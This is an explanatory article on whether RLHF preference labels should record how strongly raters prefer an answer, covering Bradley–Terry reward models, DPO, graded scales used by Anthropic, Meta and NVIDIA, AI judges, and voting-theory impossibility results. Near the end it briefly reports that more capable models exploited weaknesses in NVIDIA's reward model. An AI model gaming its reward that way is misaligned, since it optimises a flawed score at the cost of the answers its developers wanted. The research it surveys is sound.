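# Should human feedback for AI training record how strongly raters prefer an answer?

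## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. The people who make these judgments, called raters, see a prompt with two or more answers and pick the better one. A developer fits a statistical model of raters' preferences to thousands of these choices, then trains the AI model to produce answers that score well on it. The method is most useful where nobody can check an answer against a key, as with a poem or the tone of a reply. Developers usually train only on which answer each rater picked. Researchers disagree about whether to record preference strength as well, meaning how much better the rater considers one answer than the other.

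A pair of answers from Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, makes the issue concrete. The prompt asks for some common data structures. One answer explains arrays, linked lists and stacks. The other reads "#NAME?", which is what a spreadsheet prints when a formula fails. In a second pair from the same data, the prompt asks what people mean by the "nuclear family". Both answers are accurate, and the better one is a little more formal and informative. Four kinds of record would hold the following:

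| Record | Data structures | Nuclear family |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | first answer better | first answer better |
| Graded label | first answer much better | first answer slightly better |
| Separate scores out of 5 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 4 |
| Price of the improvement | 6.34 | 0.13 |

The prices are real labels from Whitfill and Slocum's raters, who said how much more the better answer was worth to them than the worse one. The grades and scores are made up for illustration. The binary labels are the same in both columns, so a developer who keeps only that row can't tell an answer that failed completely from one that was a bit chatty.

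If raters score each answer separately, subtracting one score from the other gives the size of the preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both scores and direct comparisons. In one case, an answer that did not follow the instruction scored much lower than its rival, and the comparison did not record how much lower. But on some pairs, the scores and the comparison did not match. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual argument for comparisons, that a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two is better.

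### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known account of the whole process. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The developers split each ranking into pairs, so that nine answers yielded 36 comparisons, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the last stage, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Raters take no part in this stage,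 so anything about their preferences that the scores don't capture is left out of the training.

Raters never supply that number. Developers get it from the comparisons by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. It assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

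Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and their difference is the reward gap. When the gap is 0, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that raters choose A 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The formula predicts probabilities because raters don't always agree. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

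Training then searches for scores that make the observed choices likely. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.13 at a gap of 2 in the right direction, and 2.13 at a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. The slope of the loss matters more here because it sets how hard one label pushes the two scores apart. It equals one minus the predicted probability of the choice, which is 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.12 at a gap of 2 in the right direction, and 0.88 at a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. The push therefore depends on how well the current scores fit the choice, not on how strongly the rater felt. If a new reward model gives all four of the answers above the same score, the nuclear family pair,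 which hardly mattered to anyone, pushes with the same force of 0.5 as the "#NAME?" pair.

A trained reward model scores some answers far apart and others close together, depending on how often raters chose one kind over the other. Suppose raters compare formal answers with chatty ones 100 times and choose the formal one 62 times. Those 62 labels push the gap between the two scores up, and the other 38 push it down. They balance at a gap of about 0.5, where each of the 62 labels pushes with a strength of 0.38 and each of the 38 with a strength of 0.62. If real answers beat error messages every time, no label pushes the gap down, so it keeps growing for as long as training runs. As Whitfill and Slocum note, most datasets compare any given pair only once, so the reward model has to learn these frequencies from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

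Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO has no separate reward model and instead computes scores from the language model itself. An answer's implicit score is β × log(probability under the model in training ÷ probability under the starting model), where β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. DPO puts these scores into the same Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the language model directly. The weight on each pair is again one minus the predicted probability. At the first step the model is identical to its starting copy, so every implicit score is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half, however strongly the rater preferred one answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) observe in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that the objective uses the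 direction of a preference but not its strength. Developers can alter either loss to accept a grade, though *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) argues that current methods largely ignore the extra signal.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

A binary label is ordinal information, which means it gives only an order. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the differences. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 put three answers in the same order as scores of 1, 9 and 10, but the middle answer is nearly as bad as the worst in the first case and nearly as good as the best in the second. Cardinal information assumes that preferences have measurable sizes. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists this among the assumptions that RLHF inherited from older work on utility, and some economists reject it.

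The order of a rater's preferences is enough to pick the best answer to a single prompt, but not always enough to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. If the risky action works nine times in ten, and the good outcome is valued at 10, the mediocre one at 5 and the catastrophe at 0, the risky action averages 9 and beats the safe one. If the mediocre outcome is valued at 9.5 instead, the safe action wins, although the order of the three outcomes has not changed.

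RLHF has the same problem because its last stage maximizes the average reward over many prompts, so a reward gap of 2 on one prompt counts as much as gaps of 0.5 on four others. The average depends on the size of each gap, but raters' labels record only which answer they preferred. The Bradley–Terry model infers the sizes from how often raters choose one answer over the other, treating frequency as strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency can be a very poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. The objection is convincing for differences that are small but obvious. It is weaker when a rater wavers because two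 answers are close in value, since frequency is then a fair guide to the size of the difference.

Graded labels put preferences in order of strength but don't measure the ratios between them. "Much better" expresses a stronger preference than "slightly better", but it could be three times as strong or thirty. Khorasani and colleagues space the steps equally in training, as 1, 2 and 3, which is a working choice and not a finding about raters. Willingness to pay could measure the ratios, with five dollars indicating a preference five times as strong as one dollar, at least if the value of money to a rater rises in proportion to the amount.

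### Strength, confidence and agreement

Preference strength is easy to confuse with how sure a rater is of the choice and how many raters agree on it. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take in a day.

- Two answers differ only in a misspelled word. Raters are certain which is better and they all agree, but they barely care.
- Two answers give different maximum doses, one of them dangerous. The difference matters a great deal to every rater. Those without medical training are guessing, though, and they split.
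- One answer states the dose and stops, and the other adds a page of warnings. Some raters strongly want the warnings and others strongly want them gone. Each camp is sure of itself, so strength and confidence are high while agreement is low.

The Bradley–Terry model represents all of this with a single number, the reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues consider a version in which the noise in people's choices varies from prompt to prompt. In that version, choice rates determine only the gap divided by the noise. A gap of 2 with a noise level of 1 and a gap of 4 with a noise level of 2 both produce an 88% choice rate. More binary labels on that prompt would estimate the 88% more precisely but still wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

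Raters can also disagree for reasons other than random error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in human-labeled preference data into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the response. In the paper's experiments, standard reward models failed to account for these disagreements. Raters may choose an answer 62% of the time because each of them is unsure, or because a firm majority disagrees with a firm minority, and a developer would presumably want to treat those cases differently.

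A graded rating does not by itself separate how much better a rater thinks an answer is from how sure the rater is. Suppose one rater values a correct dose 100 points more than a wrong one and is 55% sure that answer A, rather than answer B, has the correct dose. On average, this rater expects A to be better by 55 − 45 = 10 points. A second rater is certain that A is better by exactly 10 points. Both could honestly tick "slightly better". Kaufmann and colleagues infer strength indirectly, from how quickly a rater responds and how far raters agree, but they warn that such signals are often noisy and mixed up with other causes, such as one rater working faster than another.

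### Three reasons for recording strength

The case for recording strength rests on three separate reasons, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Even with a single judge, a change in training can improve some answers and make others worse, so someone has to decide which changes matter more. Whitfill and Slocum frame the question this way, with only the developer's preferences to satisfy. If we accept the two prices in the table, a new model that fixes one "#NAME?" answer but makes 48 answers like the nuclear family one slightly worse still comes out ahead, by 6.34 to 6.24. On a count of binary labels, it loses 48 to 1. Collecting more or cleaner comparisons would not solve this problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on comparisons alone can produce a significantly suboptimal model even when the comparisons are unlimited and free of noise.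 We need evidence that the strengths people report match the trade-offs they would actually make. For example, someone who puts a high price on one improvement and a low price on two others should also prefer a model that delivers the first over one that delivers the other two.

How to weigh raters fairly when they disagree is a separate question. Developers typically train a reward model on pooled comparisons from many crowdworkers, and Lambert and colleagues note that this raises the question of whose values the model encodes. If 60 raters slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer the other, binary labels produce a reward gap of about 0.4 in favor of the majority, and the 40 cannot show that they had more at stake. Whether they should be able to is partly a moral question, but it also depends on whether one person's "much better" means the same as another's, and on whether raters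 would inflate their grades to gain weight. A study of one rater's consistency cannot answer either of those last two questions.

Recording strength might also just make the data less noisy. If a rater strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, then the rater prefers B to C, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a developer can infer this without collecting the comparison. In their simulations with artificial response times, a method that used strength matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared labels with two, three and five levels, and the finer labels gave more accurate reward models on data both similar to and different from the training set. The natural test of this benefit is whether graded labels lead to more accurate predictions on new comparisons than a larger set of binary labels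 collected on the same budget. Asking raters how confident they are might work as well or better, since developers most want to discount the labels that raters were unsure about.

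## What developers record and what they discard

The preference for comparisons over scores dates from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of a robot or a game, each clip one or two seconds long. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and threw out pairs that a contractor couldn't compare.

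The researchers didn't ask for scores, mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This was especially true for the robot tasks and for tricks such as a backflip, which had no ready-made measure of success.

Christiano and colleagues also compared the two formats using a program instead of human raters. The program could label clips perfectly because the robot tasks and games have built-in rewards. One reward model learned which of two clips had earned more, and another learned to predict each clip's total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, and the researchers thought this was probably because the rewards varied so much in scale, which makes totals hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. They noted that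 reducing the rewards this way wouldn't suit the robot tasks, where their relative sizes matter. Since the labels contained no human error, the result concerns the difficulty of fitting a model to numbers of very different sizes and is no evidence that people can't report how strongly they prefer a clip. The experiment also didn't test a compromise between the formats, which is to ask which clip is better and by how much.

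### The scales

Several developers have since adopted that compromise. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's early raters chose between two answers by pressing one of a row of buttons. Lambert says the scale had eight points, an even number, so raters could not record a tie. Meta used four levels of strength for both *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). NVIDIA's raters scored each answer separately for *HelpSteer2* (2024). They also compared the same answers on a graded scale, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released those comparisons a few months later. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale on a larger and more varied set of prompts.

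| Data | Year | What raters could choose | What training used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 2022 | Eight points running from A to B | Binary labels, without the weakest level |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Significantly better, better, slightly better, negligibly better / unsure | Direction and grade |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Significantly better, better, slightly better, marginally better | Binary labels, from the top two levels only |
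| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | A score from 0 to 4 for each answer, on helpfulness and four other qualities | The scores |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Much better, better, slightly better (in either direction), or neither response is valid | Direction, with and without the grade |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Same as HelpSteer2-Preference | Direction and grade |

The top levels of developers' scales look much alike, but the bottom ones differ in meaning. Llama 2's lowest level covered both negligible differences and unsure raters, so nobody can separate weak preferences from doubtful ones afterwards. Meta's wording for Llama 3 no longer mentions being unsure. Anthropic told its raters to press a button near the middle if two answers were equally good or bad, and especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model bad behavior. A press near the middle could therefore mean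 that the answers were about equal or that the model shouldn't learn from either. NVIDIA gave raters a separate option for answers the model shouldn't learn from. It offered no tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted raters to choose a side and look harder at small differences.

NVIDIA collected both separate scores and graded comparisons for the same answers. The helpfulness scores ran from 0 (no use at all) to 4 (extremely helpful). In 93.4% of pairs where raters judged one answer much better, the helpfulness scores differed by 3 or 4 points. The scores were too coarse for close pairs, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues tried turning differences in scores into preferences and got comparatively poor training data. They suspect that people judge differently when they rate answers one at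 a time. A developer who wants graded comparisons should probably ask for them directly.

### What happens to the grade

According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce grades of preference to binary labels before training. In Anthropic's early work, for example, Bai and colleagues, whose data came to about 160,000 comparisons, left out those at the weakest level and treated the rest as binary and equal in weight, so a rater who pressed the outermost button had no more influence than one who pressed the second button from the middle.

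Meta went further with Llama 2, for which it collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. It used the grade as a margin, which trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the rater's preference was stronger. It also used the grade to check the reward model. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, but in only 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, which is barely above chance. Meta considered accuracy on the clearly different pairs the most important for improving the chat model. Even if the grade never enters the loss, developers can use it to see whether the reward model's mistakes are serious or trivial.

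For Llama 3, Meta kept a four-level scale but removed the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling" without giving figures. It still used the grades to select data, training both the reward model and the language model (by DPO) only on pairs that raters had marked "significantly better" or "better". In effect, it gave those pairs equal weight and the rest none. If raters had graded the two pairs from the first section honestly, Meta would have kept the "#NAME?" pair and discarded the nuclear family pair.

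This filter is simple, and it makes sense if the weakest labels are mostly noise. But raters presumably disagree most often on the pairs they grade as nearly equal, and removing those disagreements leaves the Bradley–Terry model with much less evidence that some differences are small.

NVIDIA's processing is the most elaborate. Three to five raters graded each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three grades spanned more than two points. Grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so that pair would be dropped. The researchers also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left about 7,100 pairs.

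Together these rules keep only pairs on which the three remaining raters chose the same answer. If three grades fall on both sides of the middle but lie within two points of one another, they must be a mix of −1s and 1s, and the average of any such mix rounds to zero. The rules can also hide a serious dispute. Suppose three raters give a pair a 3 and two give it a −3. The three closest grades are all 3s, so the pair enters the training data as "much better", with no record of the two raters who strongly disagreed. That is reasonable if the two made a mistake. If they wanted a different kind of answer, discarding their grades settles by majority whose preferences count.

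In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the grade and without it. One of their methods multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" pair had three times as much influence on training as a "slightly better" one at the same reward gap. Wang and colleagues used this method again in 2025, with more than 40,000 samples from over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. Grades from the vendor Scale AI, which handled general, science and coding prompts, clustered around 2 in each direction, while grades from the vendor Translated, which handled prompts in languages other than English, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers therefore closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, multiplying by the grade gives some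 pairs extra weight because of how a vendor trained its raters.

### Grades from AI judges

Some developers get their grades from an AI model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a reward model from INF Tech, trained on about 80,000 existing preference pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded how much better the chosen answer was in each pair, and the grade set the pair's weight in training. Other developers discard an AI judge's grades, just as they discard human ones. GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, in place of human raters. According to Lambert, developers usually turn these scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring answer with a random lower-scoring one, which discards the size of the difference.

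Wang and colleagues warn that such data can be no better than the judge, and that GPT-4 is known to favor its own answers. Grades of strength have a further problem, because a grade from GPT-4o is a guess about how much a difference matters to people. The guess may be good, and it is certainly cheaper than asking them, but it can't show what trade-offs any actual person would make.

NVIDIA's recent models combine the two sources. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers trained a large language model as a judge on data that included HelpSteer3 and votes from the public website Arena, where visitors compare chatbots. The judge reads two answers, reasons about them, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first answer is far superior and 6 that the second is. In training, the judge loses one point for each point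 that either score or the ranking is off from its label, and ten points for a badly formatted verdict. Suppose the labels for the "#NAME?" pair were scores of 5 and 1 and a ranking of 1. A judge that gave scores of 5 and 4 and a ranking of 3 would lose 0 + 3 + 2 = 5 points for understating the difference, but it would lose nothing on a binary label because it picked the right winner.

The judge's scores then serve as the reward for the model in training. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the judge compares each answer with the next and the last with the first. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. An answer's reward, before adjustments for length, is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. The strength of the judge's preferences therefore directly affects the reward in the last stage of training, without the Bradley–Terry model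 in between.

The sizes of the score gaps still depend partly on arbitrary choices. When the judge gives two answers the same helpfulness score, the developers use the ranking to break the tie. They add 3.5 minus the ranking to the first answer's score and subtract the same amount from the second's. With a ranking of 2, two answers that both scored 4 end up at 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of three points. If the judge had scored them 5 and 4 with the same ranking, the gap would have been only one point, and nothing about the answers explains why a tie should lead to the larger gap.

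NVIDIA has kept this approach in 2026. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the preference data and the same kind of judge, but compared all pairs of answers to each prompt. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA built a larger judge because more capable models had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This judge can also score answers against user-supplied principles, but only its overall scores are used as reward.

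### What developers keep to themselves

These accounts cover only a small part of the industry. Anthropic's is from 2022 and Meta's are from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show what those companies do with grades today. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he writes, no open model comes with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and outsiders don't know how the latest models balance human and AI labels. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences. Human labels probably still matter to the leading companies, since Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data.

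Companies also collect preferences from people who use their products, usually in a simpler form. Lambert's examples are ChatGPT, which shows a user two answers to choose from; Midjourney, an image generator that records which picture a user selects; and chat services with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users can show which answer they like but not how much. Whether a company trains on these choices or only uses them to compare its models varies by product.

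Developers can clearly collect preference strength at scale. A rater can give a grade with the same click that picks an answer, and Meta gathered grades along with more than a million comparisons. It is harder to learn from what developers did with the grades, because they rarely changed one thing at a time. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta removed the margin, but it also changed the underlying model and discarded the two weaker levels, so a margin would have had only two levels to distinguish. It also did not specify what had stopped improving. For Llama 2, it had judged reward models by how often they gave the preferred answer the higher score, and a reward model can do that perfectly while getting the size of every gap between scores wrong. If Meta used the same measure for Llama 3, its decision suggests that more data can replace a margin in ranking answers correctly, but it doesn't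 show whether the reward model had learned which improvements matter most.

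## Theory for a single judge: what binary labels cannot reveal

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still lead a developer to the worse of two AI models. This can happen even with a single judge whose preferences are perfectly consistent. Whitfill and Slocum take the judge to be the developer, and prove that no training method using only binary labels can always find the model the developer likes best among those that training could produce.

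### Same labels, opposite best models

Their example has three prompts and two models. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 to the developer. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model A is better, because 100 is more than 0.2 + 0.2, but model B wins two comparisons out of three. Now add a second, made-up developer who prefers the same answer on every prompt but hardly cares about the medical one:

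| | Medical prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label, both developers | A | B | B | not recorded |
| Size of the improvement, first developer | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A, by 100 to 0.4 |
| Size of the improvement, second developer | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | B, by 0.4 to 0.3 |

No method can always find the best model from binary labels alone. To be right for the first developer, it must return model A when given that developer's labels. The second developer's labels are identical, so it would return model A again, which is the wrong model for the second developer. Whitfill and Slocum's own proof needs only two prompts, with each model answering one of them better. The result applies to RLHF, DPO and any other method that uses only these labels. More data does not help, because the two developers would agree on every further label too.

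The argument assumes that we can add up values across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum derive this from four standard conditions on a developer's preferences between models. The developer can compare any two models, prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C, keeps a clear preference after a tiny change, and keeps a preference between two models when each is mixed with the same third one. Under these conditions, answers can be scored so that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total. Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt, or multiplying all the scores on all prompts by the same positive number, doesn't change which model is best. Multiplying the scores on only one prompt can change which model is best, but binary labels cannot detect this because the order of the answers stays the same.

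Much the same argument applies to graded labels. If a developer marks the medical improvement "much better" and the other two "slightly better", the improvements could be worth 100, 0.2 and 0.2, or 3, 2 and 2. Model A is better in the first case and model B in the second. Grades would rule out many, but not all, of the possibilities that binary labels leave open.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that if the labels give exactly how much better one answer is than the other, for every pair of answers to every prompt, training with a reward model fitted to those amounts will lead to the best available model. They propose willingness to pay as the measure. The result is not surprising, since such labels contain everything the developer needs to add up. The proof leaves open whether people can supply them.

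None of this matters if one available model gives the better answer to every prompt. To look for trade-offs between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during an actual DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, so a higher final loss means that training shifted the model toward the rejected answer. They take this as evidence that training makes the model worse on some prompts to make it better on others. That is plausible, but the model did not train on these pairs, and some losses may have risen only because it failed to predict the labels.

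### How large the loss can be

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that a method will sometimes choose the wrong model, but not how much worse that model will be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi answer this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* by treating training as an election. The candidates are capabilities that the model already has, such as answering directly or checking each step. The voters are prompts, and each prompt's ballot ranks the capabilities by how good an answer they produce. Training adds no capabilities but selects which one to use on each prompt, and it must use the same one on prompts that the model can't tell apart.

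Their opening example has three capabilities and three prompts that the model can't distinguish, so it must choose one capability for all of them. The published version uses letters for some of the utilities, and the table fills in numbers that fit:

| Capability | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Borda points | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
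| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.3 |

Borda count gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place, so it elects A, even though capability C has the highest total value. C never comes first, but it is never bad. Zhao and colleagues draw on earlier work showing that standard RLHF makes the same choice as Borda count. Another voting rule would not solve the problem, because the ballots don't record how much each capability is worth. If C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, its total would fall to 0.3 and A would be the right choice, but all three ballots would stay the same.

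They argue that backtracking, where a model goes back to check or redo a step, is a real capability of this kind. It lengthens correct answers to easy problems but can fix wrong answers to hard ones. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, choose, as a rater would, between two correct answers, a direct one and one with backtracking. When they used the shortest answer of each kind to reduce the effect of length, Gemini still chose the direct answer 56% to 78% of the time, depending on the problems and the instructions. Both answers were always correct, so the experiment leaves out the cases where backtracking helps most. A rater who saw that the direct answer was wrong would presumably choose the other one, and that label would count in favor of backtracking. But if raters slightly prefer the direct answer on 70 easy problems and strongly prefer backtracking on 30 hard ones, binary labels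 still favor the direct answer by 70 to 30.

In the three-prompt example, the wrong choice reduces utility only slightly, from 2.3 to 2. The general theorem shows that the loss can be much larger. It measures the loss by distortion, which is the average utility of the best model that training could have produced, divided by the average utility of the model it did produce. For any pretrained model and any training method, there are preferences under which distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of capabilities. This holds even if the developer can request unlimited error-free comparisons during training, and even if the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, so that no single prompt can outweigh all the others. The main condition is that there are far more prompts than capabilities or kinds of prompt that the model can distinguish.

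A simplified version of the proof shows where the loss comes from. It has 100 capabilities and 1,000 prompts that the model can't tell apart, split into ten groups of 100. Capability 1 is best on the first group, capability 2 on the second, and so on. Below first place, all the ballots follow the same order. The training method receives only these ballots and must select one capability or a random mixture. Either way, it will use at least one of the ten winners on no more than a tenth of the prompts. Suppose that winner is capability 7.

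The ballots are consistent with the following utilities. On the seventh group, capability 7 is worth almost 1 and every other capability is worth almost nothing. On the other 900 prompts, every capability is worth about 0.01. The trained model's total utility is then at most 19, with at most 10 from the seventh group and 9 from the rest. A model that always used capability 7 would have a total utility of 100 + 9 = 109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 capabilities and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 50.

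We should not read the square root as a forecast. Nobody can count a model's capabilities, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate how this kind of training improves models. The proof also sets the utilities to suit its purpose after the method has made its choice, and no real developer's preferences work that way. The proof does rule out any general guarantee for training on comparisons alone.

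### How much cardinal information is enough

A developer may not need to measure the strength of every preference. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019), where each voter ranks all m candidates and then answers questions about how much they value some of them. A number of questions per voter proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are.

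Their method sorts each voter's candidates into bands by value. The voter first states what their favorite is worth. The method then searches down the voter's ranking for the last candidate worth at least, for example, half as much, then a quarter, then an eighth. With m candidates, each search takes about log m questions because every answer halves the part of the ranking still to be searched, and about log m bands cover all the candidates that matter. For 1,024 candidates, log m is 10 in base 2, so each voter answers on the order of 100 questions instead of 1,024. The method treats every candidate in a band as if it were worth as much as the lowest one there and adds up these values across voters. The candidate with the highest total wins.

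In theory, rough judgments of ratio from human raters are enough. Their answers can be wrong by a constant factor, such as double the true value, and the guarantee gets worse only by a constant. If each voter's values add up to the same total, yes-or-no questions of the form "is this at least d times as good as that?" also suffice.

The saving is smaller than it may sound, because Amanatidis and colleagues count questions per voter. In Zhao and colleagues' analogy, the voters are prompts, so a developer would need a full ranking and then perhaps dozens of further judgments for every prompt, whereas a typical preference dataset has one comparison per prompt. Amanatidis and colleagues also prove that if the number of questions per voter is fixed, the worst-case loss of any rule that doesn't use chance still grows with the number of candidates, m. According to the survey *Distortion in Social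 Choice Problems* (2021), they conjectured that about log m questions per voter would be enough to prevent this growth. In practice, a reward model could apply what it learns about preference strength on one prompt to similar prompts, which the theory doesn't take into account.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest simpler options. Raters could flag especially poor answers, or declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. Under the tie rule, raters in the three-prompt example would call A and C equal on the first two prompts, where they differ by only 0.1. If a tie splits the points, C now scores 4, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so the best capability wins. The tie rule is a crude measure of strength because it only records whether a difference passes a single threshold. Zhao and colleagues expect it to work only for tasks where a coarse notion of success, such as pass or fail, is good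 enough.

### Reading strength from inconsistent choices

Both impossibility proofs assume that the judge always picks the better answer. Real people sometimes pick the worse one, and the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often they do. Suppose model A's improvement on the medical prompt is worth 1, model B's two improvements are worth 0.4 each, and the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Over many repetitions, the judge picks the better answer 73% of the time on the medical prompt and 60% of the time on the others. From these binary labels alone, a developer can recover the gaps of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 and conclude that model A is better by 1 to 0.8.

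Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn this into a general method. It compares new behavior with a fixed reference many times and converts the share of comparisons that the new behavior wins into a score. They prove that standard learning algorithms can use these scores to find a nearly optimal policy, as long as the algorithms tolerate small errors. The proof assumes that the developer knows the formula connecting value differences to choice rates, and that the formula's slope stays above some positive minimum, so that a larger difference always raises the rate. They also show that if either condition fails, the best policy can be impossible to identify.

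This means that a judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who doesn't, because a perfect judge always picks the better answer, whether it is better by 0.2 or by 100. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that comparisons with the right kind of noise narrow down the possible reward functions more than noiseless ones do. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For noiseless choices, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives cases where two reward functions with different best policies produce the same preferences, so no analysis of the data could tell them apart.

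Developers rarely have the repeated judgments that this method needs. Even with 100 independent repeats of each comparison, chance would typically move the 73% and the 60% by four or five points, and a rater who remembers their first choice wouldn't give independent repeats. Developers can instead estimate the rates from similar pairs. This can work for common differences, such as formal versus chatty answers, when the data contain thousands of examples, but it is less likely to work for a rare and serious error.

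Pooled choices from many people cannot replace repeated choices by one person. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalyzes a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would turn the first two rates into gaps of 1.66 and 0.32, and predict about 88% for the third. Si shows that four groups of people, each always following a fixed ranking, would produce exactly the observed rates. In that case, the gap of 1.66 would reflect how many people prefer KitKat to M&M's, not how strongly any of them prefers it.

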